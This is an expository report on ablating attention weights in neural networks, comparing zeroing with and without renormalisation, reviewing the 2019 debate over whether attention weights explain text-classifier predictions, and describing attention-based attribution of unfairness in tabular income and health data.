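# Ablating attention weights to attribute model behaviour to input features

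## What attention weights do and how their effect is removed

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines several inputs into one vector by taking their weighted average. The inputs can be the words of a sentence, the regions of an image or the columns of a table, and the network computes new weights for each example. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) traces the modern form to machine translation, from which it spread to text classification, image captioning and speech recognition. Attention is also the central part of the transformer, the architecture used in current language models.

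Each input gets its own attention weight, and Brauwers and Frasincar interpret these weights as direct indications of how important each input is relative to the others. Other researchers test this by setting the weights on one input to zero in a trained model, running the model again, and attributing any change to that input. Removing part of a computation to measure its effect is called ablation, and this report calls the input under study a feature. "Setting the weights to zero" can mean more than one operation, and these operations give different results even in a model with three inputs.

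### From scores to a weighted sum

An attention layer starts from a query, a vector q that represents what information the model needs at this point. Each input i supplies two vectors, usually linear transformations of its own representation: a key kᵢ, which the layer compares with the query, and a value vᵢ, which carries the content that the layer passes on. The comparison gives a score eᵢ, for instance the dot product of q and kᵢ. Scores can be any real numbers, so the layer converts them into weights with the softmax function:

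aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

and then forms the pooled vector

r = Σᵢ aᵢ·vᵢ.

Scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they depend on each other. Raising the score of one input lowers the weight of every other input, even if the other scores stay the same.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the same computation for many queries at once:

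Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)·V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading this row by row, and that is the easiest way in. Each row of the softmax matrix is a probability vector that belongs to one query, and multiplying it by V gives that query's weighted average. The division by √dₖ is housekeeping. If the coordinates of queries and keys have roughly unit variance, their dot product has a variance of about dₖ, and without the correction long vectors would push the softmax towards putting nearly all the weight on one input early in training.

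### One layer or many

How much we can learn from a single weight depends on where the attention layer sits in the model. The clearest case is the classifier for tables of personal data in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). Every column has its own learned vector. One attention layer scores these vectors against a single learned query vector, sums them using the resulting weights, and passes the result to two dense layers that output a yes or a no. Each column has one weight per person, and its content reaches the output only through the weighted sum.

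Text classifiers often have an encoder that processes the words before the attention layer. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) studies models with a recurrent encoder, which reads the whole sequence, models with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word with its close neighbours, and models with no encoder. With either encoder, the vector at the position of "good" may already contain information about a "not" earlier in the sentence. This mixing is called contextualisation. Zeroing the attention weight on "not" does not remove that information from the vector for "good", so it can still reach the output, which is called leakage.

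A transformer contextualises its input at every layer. Its attention layers are stacked, and each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned projections. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers with eight heads each. Every position in the text has its own query in every head. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so a position keeps its own content whatever it attends to.

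A word therefore receives many attention weights, not one. The smallest standard version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. If 20 words follow a given word, and each word takes up one position, those later positions place 144 × 20 = 2,880 weights on it. Anyone who ablates attention in such a model has to state which attending positions, layers and heads they removed weights from. A selective version of this, which blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen others in chosen layers, is usually called attention knockout.

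### Three operations

Suppose a researcher wants to remove feature k, whose weight is aₖ, from one attention layer.

The most literal method, zeroing without renormalisation, sets aₖ to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The remaining weights then add up to 1 − aₖ, so the result is no longer an average. Replacing the value vector vₖ with zeros has the same effect on the sum. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026), a study of how many words a language model draws on, uses this operation and calls it deletion. The bias-reduction algorithm of Mehrabi and colleagues also fits this category, since it multiplies a feature's weight by a factor below 1 and has no step that rescales the others.

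Zeroing with renormalisation sets aₖ to 0, then divides every other weight by 1 − aₖ so that they add up to 1 again. Serrano and Smith chose this version because, without rescaling, the pooled vector shrinks towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. The model's behaviour on such an off-distribution vector may not represent its behaviour on real inputs. The choice can change the measured effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one token from a robot-control model moved its planned actions by a median of 0.036 with renormalisation and 0.238 without.

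A researcher can also set the score eₖ to minus infinity before the softmax. The feature then gets no weight, because exp(−∞) is 0. Vaswani and colleagues did this in the original transformer to stop a position from attending to words that come after it.

Setting the score to minus infinity looks like a third kind of removal, but within one layer it gives exactly the same weights as zeroing with renormalisation. Write Z for the softmax denominator, so that exp(eᵢ) = aᵢ·Z for every input. Taking feature k out of the softmax removes aₖ·Z from the denominator and leaves (1 − aₖ)·Z. Any other input keeps its numerator, so its new weight is

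aᵢ·Z / ((1 − aₖ)·Z) = aᵢ / (1 − aₖ).

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) give this derivation for whole sets of blocked inputs in *WISH*, a method for explaining which image regions contributed to a generated word. The result extends to partial removal. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which describes a technique for finding causal links between time series, gives the general identity that adding the logarithm of a mask value to a score is the same as multiplying the weight by that value and then renormalising, whereas multiplying without renormalising is a different operation.

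The equality holds only when the inputs to the layer are fixed. In a deep model, an ablation in one layer changes the inputs to the next, which then computes new scores. Recording the weights from an ordinary run, rescaling them and forcing them on every layer will therefore give different results from masking the scores and letting the model recompute. Renormalisation is also impossible if a feature holds all the weight (aₖ = 1), because removing it leaves no weight to rescale. Serrano and Smith faced a related case when they removed inputs one at a time, and they substituted a vector of zeros once none was left.

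### How far the pooled vector moves

The effect on the pooled vector r follows in a few lines. Drop the subscript and let the feature have weight a and value v. Without renormalisation, the new pooled vector is r − a·v, so the change is

−a·v.

With renormalisation, the new pooled vector is (r − a·v)/(1 − a). Subtracting r gives

(r − a·v − r + a·r)/(1 − a) = (a/(1 − a))·(r − v).

Without renormalisation, the layer's output loses the feature's contribution, so the change depends on how far v is from zero. With renormalisation, the feature's weight is redistributed to the other inputs in proportion to their own weights, so the change depends on how far v is from r, the average that includes v. Removing a feature with renormalisation can therefore have almost no effect even when the feature holds most of the weight, provided v is close to r.

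For example, three features might have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 1, 0 and −1 (single numbers for simplicity). Their pooled value is 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3.

| Feature removed | Weight | Value | New pooled value without renormalisation | Change | New pooled value with renormalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.70 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 | +0.13 |
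| Third | 0.2 | −1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.625 | +0.325 |

The second feature has no effect under one operation and a visible effect under the other. The third feature has a smaller weight than the second but changes the result more under both operations. So ranking the features by weight gives a different order from ranking them by effect, even without an encoder, further layers or any nonlinearity after the sum.

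Changing the values to 0.3, 1 and −0.75 leaves the pooled value at 0.3 and makes the point about heavily weighted features clearer. The first feature still has half of the weight, but removing it with renormalisation gives (0.3 − 0.15)/0.5 = 0.3, so the pooled value does not change. Removing it without renormalisation halves the pooled value to 0.15.

Either operation can give the larger change. Mudarisov and colleagues compare the two using m, the renormalised average of the remaining values. The change is −a·v without renormalisation and a·(m − v) with it, so renormalising makes the change smaller when v is closer to m than to zero, and larger otherwise. In all three rows of the table, the change is larger with renormalisation. Mudarisov and colleagues also observe that adding the same constant to every value alters the change without renormalisation but not the change with it. Adding 10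 to each value in the table, for example, raises the pooled value to 10.3. Removing the second feature without renormalisation then shifts the pooled value by −3 instead of 0, while the shift with renormalisation is still +0.13.

Renormalising the remaining weights after zeroing one can change the attributions. The weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to r, and the next layer can cancel it with its bias term. Two models could therefore make identical predictions on every input and yet receive different attributions from zeroing without renormalisation. Zeroing with renormalisation has the advantage of giving both models the same attributions. However, it compares the feature with the average of the others, so, oddly, a feature whose value matches that average scores zero.

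The effect on the output also depends on later layers, which may amplify the change in the pooled vector r or be insensitive to its direction. For small changes, the effect is approximately the gradient of the output with respect to r, multiplied by the change in r. Wahba and colleagues use an estimate of this form to avoid running thousands of separate ablations. In six models that process images and text, their estimates ranked heads almost exactly as the real ablations did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999. This is good evidence that the formula describes one head in one layer, but they measured the outcome at that same layer, so the result does not cover the effect of later layers.

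### Measuring the outcome

The studies differ as much in what they measure as in what they remove. Serrano and Smith use two measures that compare the model with itself and need no correct answers. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the output probabilities before the ablation, p, and after it, q. With m now standing for the midpoint (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½·Σ p·log(p/m) + ½·Σ q·log(q/m),

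where the sums run over the classes. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no class in common. Their other measure is the decision flip, which records only whether the most probable class has changed.

The two measures can disagree badly. If a two-class model's confidence in its answer falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.063 (in natural logarithms) and the decision does not flip. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the divergence is only about 0.0002, but the decision flips. Counting flips therefore gives a lot of influence to examples on which the model was already undecided, and misses large losses of confidence on other examples.

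Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true labels, so it depends on those labels as well as on the model's decisions. It can stay constant while many decisions change, because the number of new errors can equal the number of new corrections.

Fairness measures compare groups of people, such as women and men. Mehrabi and colleagues use three of them, each defined for a model with a positive and a negative class:

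- Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the largest gap between any two groups in the rate of positive predictions. True labels play no part in it.
- Equality of opportunity difference is the same gap among people whose true label is positive. It compares true positive rates.
- Equalised odds difference takes that gap and the corresponding gap among people whose true label is negative, and reports the larger.

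The true positive rate difference (TPRD) is the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identifies members of a class, such as nurses. With two groups and the positive class, it has the same size as the equality of opportunity difference.

Suppose a model classifies 100 women, 40 of whom truly belong to the positive class, and 100 men, 60 of whom do. It correctly labels 24 of the 40 women and 42 of the 60 men as positive, and wrongly labels 6 of the other 60 women and 12 of the other 40 men as positive. It therefore labels 30% of women and 54% of men as positive, so the SPD is 0.24. The true positive rates are 60% and 70%, so the equality of opportunity difference and the TPRD are both 0.10. The false positive rates are 10% and 30%, which makes the equalised odds difference 0.20. These metrics give three different values for the same classifier, and an ablation may lower one while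 raising another.

To attribute unfairness to a feature, Mehrabi and colleagues subtract the SPD of the ablated model from the SPD of the original. If the result is positive, the model is fairer without the feature's contribution, and they count the feature as a source of unfairness. If it is negative, the feature was reducing the gap. This method can miss a feature's effect because SPD measures the size of a gap but not its direction. For example, if removing a feature turns a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women, its attribution is zero.

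### Direct and total effects

All of these comparisons are interventions in the sense of causal inference, because the experimenter sets a quantity to a chosen value instead of observing the values it happens to take. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the total effect of an intervention, which is the whole change in the outcome by any route, from the direct effect, which is the change that remains when the intermediate variables are held fixed.

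In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect, including the effect of the aspirin, determines whether it benefits the population as things stand. Deciding whether doctors should discourage aspirin during treatment requires the direct effect, which is measured with aspirin held at a fixed level. The direct effect can depend on that level. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin, the direct effect is zero when aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but not when it is held at a positive level. Pearl calls the effect with intermediates kept at their natural, untreated values the natural direct effect, and the effect with intermediates fixed at a level the investigator chooses the controlled direct effect.

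Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under as many conditions as they like, whereas a patient cannot both take and not take a drug. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in language models, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1, and this proportional increase of roughly 93 is the total effect of the edit in this sentence. To measure the indirect effect through a given attention head, they keep the original text but give the head the attention weights it would have had under the edited text. To measure the direct effect, which bypasses the head, they edit the text but hold the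 head at its original state.

Zeroing an attention weight changes an intermediate step between the input and the output. In a model with contextualisation, this removes one route by which a word can affect the output and leaves the others open. Serrano and Smith deliberately erase weights at the attention layer to separate its contribution from that of the encoder before it. A small effect in their test means that the vector at that position mattered little to the final layer, but the word itself may still have mattered a great deal through the vectors at neighbouring positions.

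Ablation isolates a feature's effect better in a one-layer model without an encoder, but the softmax complicates it. A feature affects the output through its own weighted value and through the softmax denominator it shares with the other inputs. Zeroing its weight and renormalising removes both effects, because the remaining weights are those the layer would have computed without the feature. Zeroing without renormalising removes only the first. The other weights still add up to 1 − a, where a is the feature's original weight, and a depends on the feature, so the length of the pooled vector still carries some information about it.

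Ablation also differs from Pearl's setting in a way that no choice of operation fully removes. His effects compare two values that a variable could actually take, such as treated and untreated, or male and female. A softmax with finite scores never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in a table where every person has a value in every column, no person's data could put the model in the ablated state.

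### Four questions about one feature

Much confusion over attention comes from treating four questions as one: what attention weight a feature has, what changes when that weight is set to zero in the trained model, what changes when the feature is deleted from the input, and what a model trained without the feature would do.

Suppose a table records a person's sex in two columns, one for sex and one for title. The model gives each of them a weight of 0.45 and a value of 1, and gives a third column a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0, so the pooled value is 0.9. Zeroing the weight on the sex column and renormalising lowers the pooled value by only 0.08, to about 0.82, because most of the removed weight goes to the title column. Deleting the entry from the input means putting something else in its place. If the table has a code for "unknown" that gets the same score but a value of −1, the pooled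 value drops by 0.9, to 0. A model trained without the sex column could put a weight of 0.9 on the title and make the same prediction as the original.

These answers are all correct, but they serve different purposes. An auditor who wants to know how an existing model reached its decisions needs one of the interventions on that model. A lender deciding whether to stop collecting a column needs the retraining result. A zeroing experiment can't provide this, because a retrained model could learn to use other columns instead.

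When a text classifier has a single attention layer, no encoder and no information about word order, deleting a word gives the same pooled vector as zeroing its attention weight and renormalising the rest. With an encoder, the results differ because deletion also removes the word's influence on the representations of its neighbours. In a table, a removed feature has to be replaced with something, and the result depends on the substitute. The survey *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts explanation methods partly by this choice. Some methods replace the feature with zeros or default values. Others average the prediction over many plausible replacements, and only some of these require the replacements to fit the person's other features. Feature ablation in the older statistical sense, also known as leave-one-covariate-out, trains a separate model without the feature and compares the losses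 on a dataset. It is the only one of these methods that shows the effect of retraining, but it requires a new model for every feature, whereas zeroing an attention weight requires only one more run of the existing model.

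## Zeroing attention in text classifiers: the 2019 test of whether weights show importance

By 2019, language researchers often displayed a model's attention weights as a heatmap over a text and took the most heavily weighted words to be the reasons for the model's prediction. Several papers that year tested this interpretation, including one by Serrano and Smith that zeroed weights in trained classifiers. Their paper is part of a wider dispute over whether attention weights can explain a prediction at all.

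### Can different weights give the same prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Most of their models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions.

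The 2019 test compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Measuring importance by leaving out one word at a time gave similarly weak correlations with attention. When the recurrent encoder was replaced with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

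In their other check, they kept the trained model and the encoded words fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. The search often found almost completely different weights that barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, for example, the largest original weight is on "waste" and the largest substitute weight is on "was", yet the model's output is 0.01 in both cases. The clearest exception was a classifier for hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words in those summaries are decisive.

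Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the substitute weights. A trained component computes the attention weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced its output with numbers chosen separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation does not become false because another exists. The classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens (words or parts of words) to a single score, so it is unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same score.

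They proposed four tests of their own:

- They trained models with all the weights fixed at the same value. On one news dataset the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the news datasets.
- They retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For texts without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the substitute weights found there less impressive.
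- They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its weights away from the original's. This worked, but for a given change in the weights the predictions shifted more than when the weights were chosen text by text.
- They imposed ready-made weights on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights.

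The last result is the best evidence for attention in this exchange, although on one medical dataset the imitator's weights worked just as well as the original's. The result indicates that trained weights hold usable information about which words matter for the task, but it doesn't show that a heavily weighted word determined a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people, or faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached its output, as an attribution made by ablation must.

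### Removing one weight

Serrano and Smith tested whether an attention weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies. This is an easier standard to meet than showing the importance of a word in the original text.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) covers classifiers trained on four datasets. Yahoo Answers contains questions labelled with one of ten topics. IMDB, Amazon and Yelp contain reviews labelled by rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five each for the other two. On each dataset, Serrano and Smith trained hierarchical networks, which use one attention layer to pool the words in each sentence and another to pool the sentences, and flat networks, which use a single attention layer over all the words. Each design was trained with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder, giving 24 models across the four datasets. They ablated only the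 final attention layer, so they removed sentences in hierarchical networks and words in flat ones. After zeroing weights, they renormalised the rest.

The first experiment compared the effect of removing the item with the highest weight with the effect of separately removing a random other item. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the exceptions, the two items tended to have similar weights. This supports using attention weights to judge importance, but the size of a weight was a poor guide to the size of its effect. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4, the two removals often had almost equal effects.

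Decision flips give a similar picture. For the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith report these percentages of test texts:

| Dataset | Neither removal flips the decision | Only removing the top item does | Only removing the random item does | Each removal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 89.6 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | 84.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Amazon | 87.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
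| Yelp | 87.7 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Cases where only removing the top item flipped the decision outnumbered cases where only the other removal did, by almost nine to one on IMDB and almost three to one on Amazon. But in roughly 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. These texts are short, averaging 4 to 16 sentences depending on the dataset, so the top sentence should have been a substantial part of the evidence.

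### Removing weights until the decision changes

Removing a single item cannot show whether the top few items matter together. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on gradients, and an order based on the product of gradient and weight. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises as an item's weight increases. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but finding it means trying every subset, and even 20 items have more than a million subsets.

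The attention order often beat the random order, but in many cases it was clearly worse than the gradient order. For ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order found a smaller flipping set than the attention order in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order found the smaller set outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product order was often slightly better than the gradient order.

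This comparison does not depend on gradients being a correct measure of importance. If removing four items in one order flips a decision and the attention order takes nine, then the attention order did not have a minimal set at the top. However, in 14 of the 24 models, removing only the top item by gradient flipped the decision less often than removing only the top item by attention. The gradient order's advantage came from texts that needed several removals.

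The formula for renormalised removal suggests why the product does well. Write gᵢ for the gradient with respect to the weight aᵢ, and ḡ for the weighted average of all the gradients. For small changes, removing item i changes the probability of the predicted class by about

(aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ))·(ḡ − gᵢ).

The attention weight controls the size of the effect, but the gradient gᵢ determines its direction. If gᵢ is above average, removing the item makes the model less confident; if it is below average, removal makes the model more confident and a flip less likely. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish these cases. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) identify this as a general limitation of attention-based explanations, since a heavily weighted input may work against the prediction it supposedly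 explains.

### Why flips come sooner without an encoder

In the flat networks with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed, although these texts often have hundreds of words and most of the weights are tiny. The share was much smaller with convolutional encoders and smaller still without an encoder. The hierarchical networks showed the same trend more weakly, probably because they attend to only a few sentences.

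The likely reason is that a recurrent encoder can spread the evidence from a few informative words across the vectors at many positions, so that evidence remains when those words' own weights are zeroed. A convolutional encoder in this experiment could spread a word's influence at most two positions to either side. In a flat network without an encoder, each vector depends only on its own word, so zeroing the weights on every occurrence of a word removes its whole contribution.

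Some of the difference arises because the networks without encoders made more fragile decisions. These networks were generally less accurate (50.2% against 56.6% for the flat networks on Amazon), and random removals usually flipped their decisions sooner too. An early flip is therefore weak evidence by itself that attention has found the important words. Comparing rankings gives better evidence, because both are tested on the same decision. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient order or better, although the product order was often more efficient than either.

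Jain and Wallace's higher correlations for their word-by-word encoder support the same conclusion. So do the results of Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), who tried to remedy the problem in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. They scale each weighted vector by a learned score specific to its word, which strengthens the link between the weight and the word. On tweets about drug reactions, with words ranked by a combination of attention and gradient, they then had to remove an average of 34% of the words to change the classifier's prediction, down from 77% without the scaling.

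### When either of two features is enough

Redundancy, like leakage, may explain why removing a heavily weighted item changes nothing. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal enough of its topic to classify it, so removing only one may not change the classification.

Suppose a question has two sentences about sport, A and B, and a general remark, C. There is no encoder. Their attention weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their values are 1, 1 and −0.5, where a positive value is evidence for "sport". The model computes the pooled value r and gives "sport" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−10r)). With renormalisation after each removal, the results are:

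| Removed | Pooled value | Probability of "sport" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| A | 0.5 | 99.3% |
| B | 0.5 | 99.3% |
| A and B | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| B and C | 1.0 | over 99.9% |

Removing either sports sentence lowers the probability by about 0.6 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by about 99.2 points and flips the decision. Someone who tested the sentences only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters to the decision.

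A feature is necessary for a decision if the decision changes without it. Neither A nor B is necessary here, but at least one of them must remain. A feature is sufficient if the decision stays the same when only that feature is left. The last row shows that A is sufficient, and by symmetry so is B. Zeroing a single feature tests whether it is necessary when all the others are present. If the decision doesn't change, the model could do without that feature on this input, but it may still have used it. To test sufficiency, researchers must remove the other features and keep this one.

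The removals alone don't determine how to divide credit between sentences A and B. Their separate effects add up to about 1.2 points, far short of the joint effect of 99.2. If we remove A first, A gets 0.6 points and B gets 98.7, and removing B first swaps these numbers. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives each sentence about 49.6 points. This is a reasonable convention, but no single removal has an effect of that size. The individual effect of 0.6 points is the one to use when deciding whether to delete one sentence, while the question of whether the model relies on sports content calls for the joint effect.

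Adding up the effects of removing features one at a time can also overstate their joint effect. If a decision needs both of two features, removing either one flips it, so the separate effects can add up to about twice the effect of removing both. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make the general point that when the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance comes from their interaction rather than from either component alone.

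In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal flipped the decision. The removed sentence may have been irrelevant, another sentence may have supplied the same evidence, or the encoder may have copied the removed sentence's evidence into other vectors. Removing sentences in pairs or larger groups would help to rule out irrelevance. Distinguishing repeated evidence from copied evidence would also require changing the text or the encoder, because in both cases the evidence remains in the other vectors.

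### Making the vectors more distinct

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the problem to the vectors that the attention layer averages. They measured how similar these vectors are using conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTM networks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

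When the vectors are nearly the same, any weighted average of them is nearly the same too, so zeroing a weight and renormalising changes little. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace could shuffle weights with so little effect.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the vectors more distinct. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with a penalty for high conicity. On IMDB, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

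They then repeated Serrano and Smith's cumulative removal test. Removing items in order of attention generally flipped decisions much sooner in the modified networks than in the ordinary ones. Paraphrase detection was an exception, perhaps because the model has to use the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary network already flipped quickly, since it tended to attend to the answer itself, and removing that made a correct answer impossible. Shuffling the weights also changed the outputs of the modified networks much more. Their weights looked more sensible too. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM gave 3.1% of its attention to punctuation, compared with 28.6% for the ordinary network.

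This is fairly strong evidence that similar vectors are one cause of unfaithful attention, because attention became more faithful when the researchers made the vectors less similar. The result is more useful for designing a new classifier than for auditing an existing one, since the modified network is a different model and may decide differently. Low conicity also doesn't rule out leakage, because two vectors can point in different directions and still both contain information about the same word.

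### How surveys judge the dispute

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews this dispute without settling it. It finds that whether attention weights show importance varies with the task. In work that it reviews, attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, behaves like a gate and its weights explain little. When the task involves a second text, as in translation or inference, changing the weights does more damage, and the weights match measures of importance better. The quick flips that Mohankumar and colleagues saw in question answering fit this pattern, but the average correlation of only 0.20 that Jain and Wallace found on CNN questions fits it less well.

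Bibal and colleagues also treat measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers often use gradients or similar methods as the standard, but these can mislead, and explanation methods agree only slightly with one another. This weakens the argument from poor correlations, because a disagreement between attention and gradients does not show which is wrong. It is much less of a problem for Serrano and Smith, who removed weights cumulatively and judged each ranking by what happened to the model's decision. Plausibility cannot replace such a test, because a model can learn to use a word while giving it hardly any attention.

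A more radical objection in the survey comes from Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), who argue that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network. This is a good objection to inferring causes from a heatmap. It applies less to zeroing, which is an intervention, so any difference it makes to the network's output is its effect. It is still doubtful whether we can attribute the effect of the vector at one position to the word that a person sees there.

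More recent reviews take a middle position. Kadem and Zheng treat attention as a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening. Brauwers and Frasincar urge extreme caution, but note that weights can help diagnose a faulty model if they show that it focuses on the wrong parts of the data. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), which applies attention models to physics, describes a consensus that attention provides at least "an" explanation, if not "the" explanation.

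*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out the sentences in a legal case that explain a prediction, then checks this explanation by removing the most heavily weighted ones. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models told not to use a particular word, illustrates why such checks are needed. Where the models were most likely to use the forbidden word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when they used the word and 0.012 when they avoided it. The study therefore treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses it.

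The 2019 evidence is weaker for language models that predict the next word. Serrano and Smith tested only final attention layers that produce one pooled vector, and warned that layers with several heads might behave differently. They also doubted that decision flips would be informative when a model chooses from a large vocabulary, because almost any disturbance might change the choice.

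## Attributing unfairness to features in income and health data

Mehrabi and colleagues zero attention weights as Serrano and Smith did, but they measure how the gap between groups changes across a whole table of people instead of how individual predictions change. They described the method in a 2021 preprint and published it in 2022 at a workshop on trustworthy language processing. Their classifier has no encoder, so the leakage that affected the text classifiers does not arise.

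Unfairness is hard to attribute in tabular data because some columns correlate with protected attributes such as sex or age. These columns are called proxy features. For example, marital status and working hours can reveal something about a person's sex, so a model can use them to treat men and women differently without using the sex column. Zeroing the protected attribute leaves its proxies in place.

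### The classifier and the attribution

With the learned vectors of the m columns, called embeddings, side by side in a matrix E, the attention layer computes

H = tanh(E), α = softmax(wᵀH), r = tanh(Eαᵀ),

where w is the single learned query vector and α holds the m attention weights. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The layer uses it once on the embeddings before scoring them and again on the weighted sum.

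When Mehrabi and colleagues zero a feature's weights for everyone, they record the changes in accuracy and statistical parity difference (SPD). They take a large fall in SPD with little loss of accuracy as a sign that the model could do without the feature. They add that the same comparison can explain a decision about one person, but SPD can't be calculated for one person, who has no rate of positive predictions. For an individual, the test can only show whether the decision flips or the model's confidence changes.

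The paper is unclear about whether the method renormalises the attention weights after setting some to zero. The diagram of the attribution step shows a "Renormalization" box after the zeroing step, but the equations, the text and the mitigation algorithm don't include renormalisation. The most natural reading is that the method renormalises when testing a feature but not when permanently reducing its weight, though the code may do otherwise.

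Whether to renormalise the remaining weights matters most when many features are removed at once. Suppose the removed features held 90% of the weight. Without renormalisation, the remaining weighted sum is only a tenth of a proper average, so it is close to zero for everyone and the dense layers receive nearly the same input for each person. Renormalisation would restore the scale, so the model might be able to distinguish people by their remaining features.

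### The mitigation algorithm

Mehrabi and colleagues then use the attributions to reduce unfairness without retraining. The algorithm takes the trained model, a set of n people and a decay rate d, which is at least 0 and less than 1. It has five steps:

1. Compute the attention weight αₖᵢ of every feature k for every person i.
2. Start an empty list of unfair features.
3. For each feature separately, zero its weights for all n people and subtract the resulting SPD from the original SPD. If the difference is zero or positive, add the feature to the list.
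4. For every feature on the list, replace αₖᵢ with d·αₖᵢ for all n people.
5. Predict with the new weights, and return the predictions and the list.

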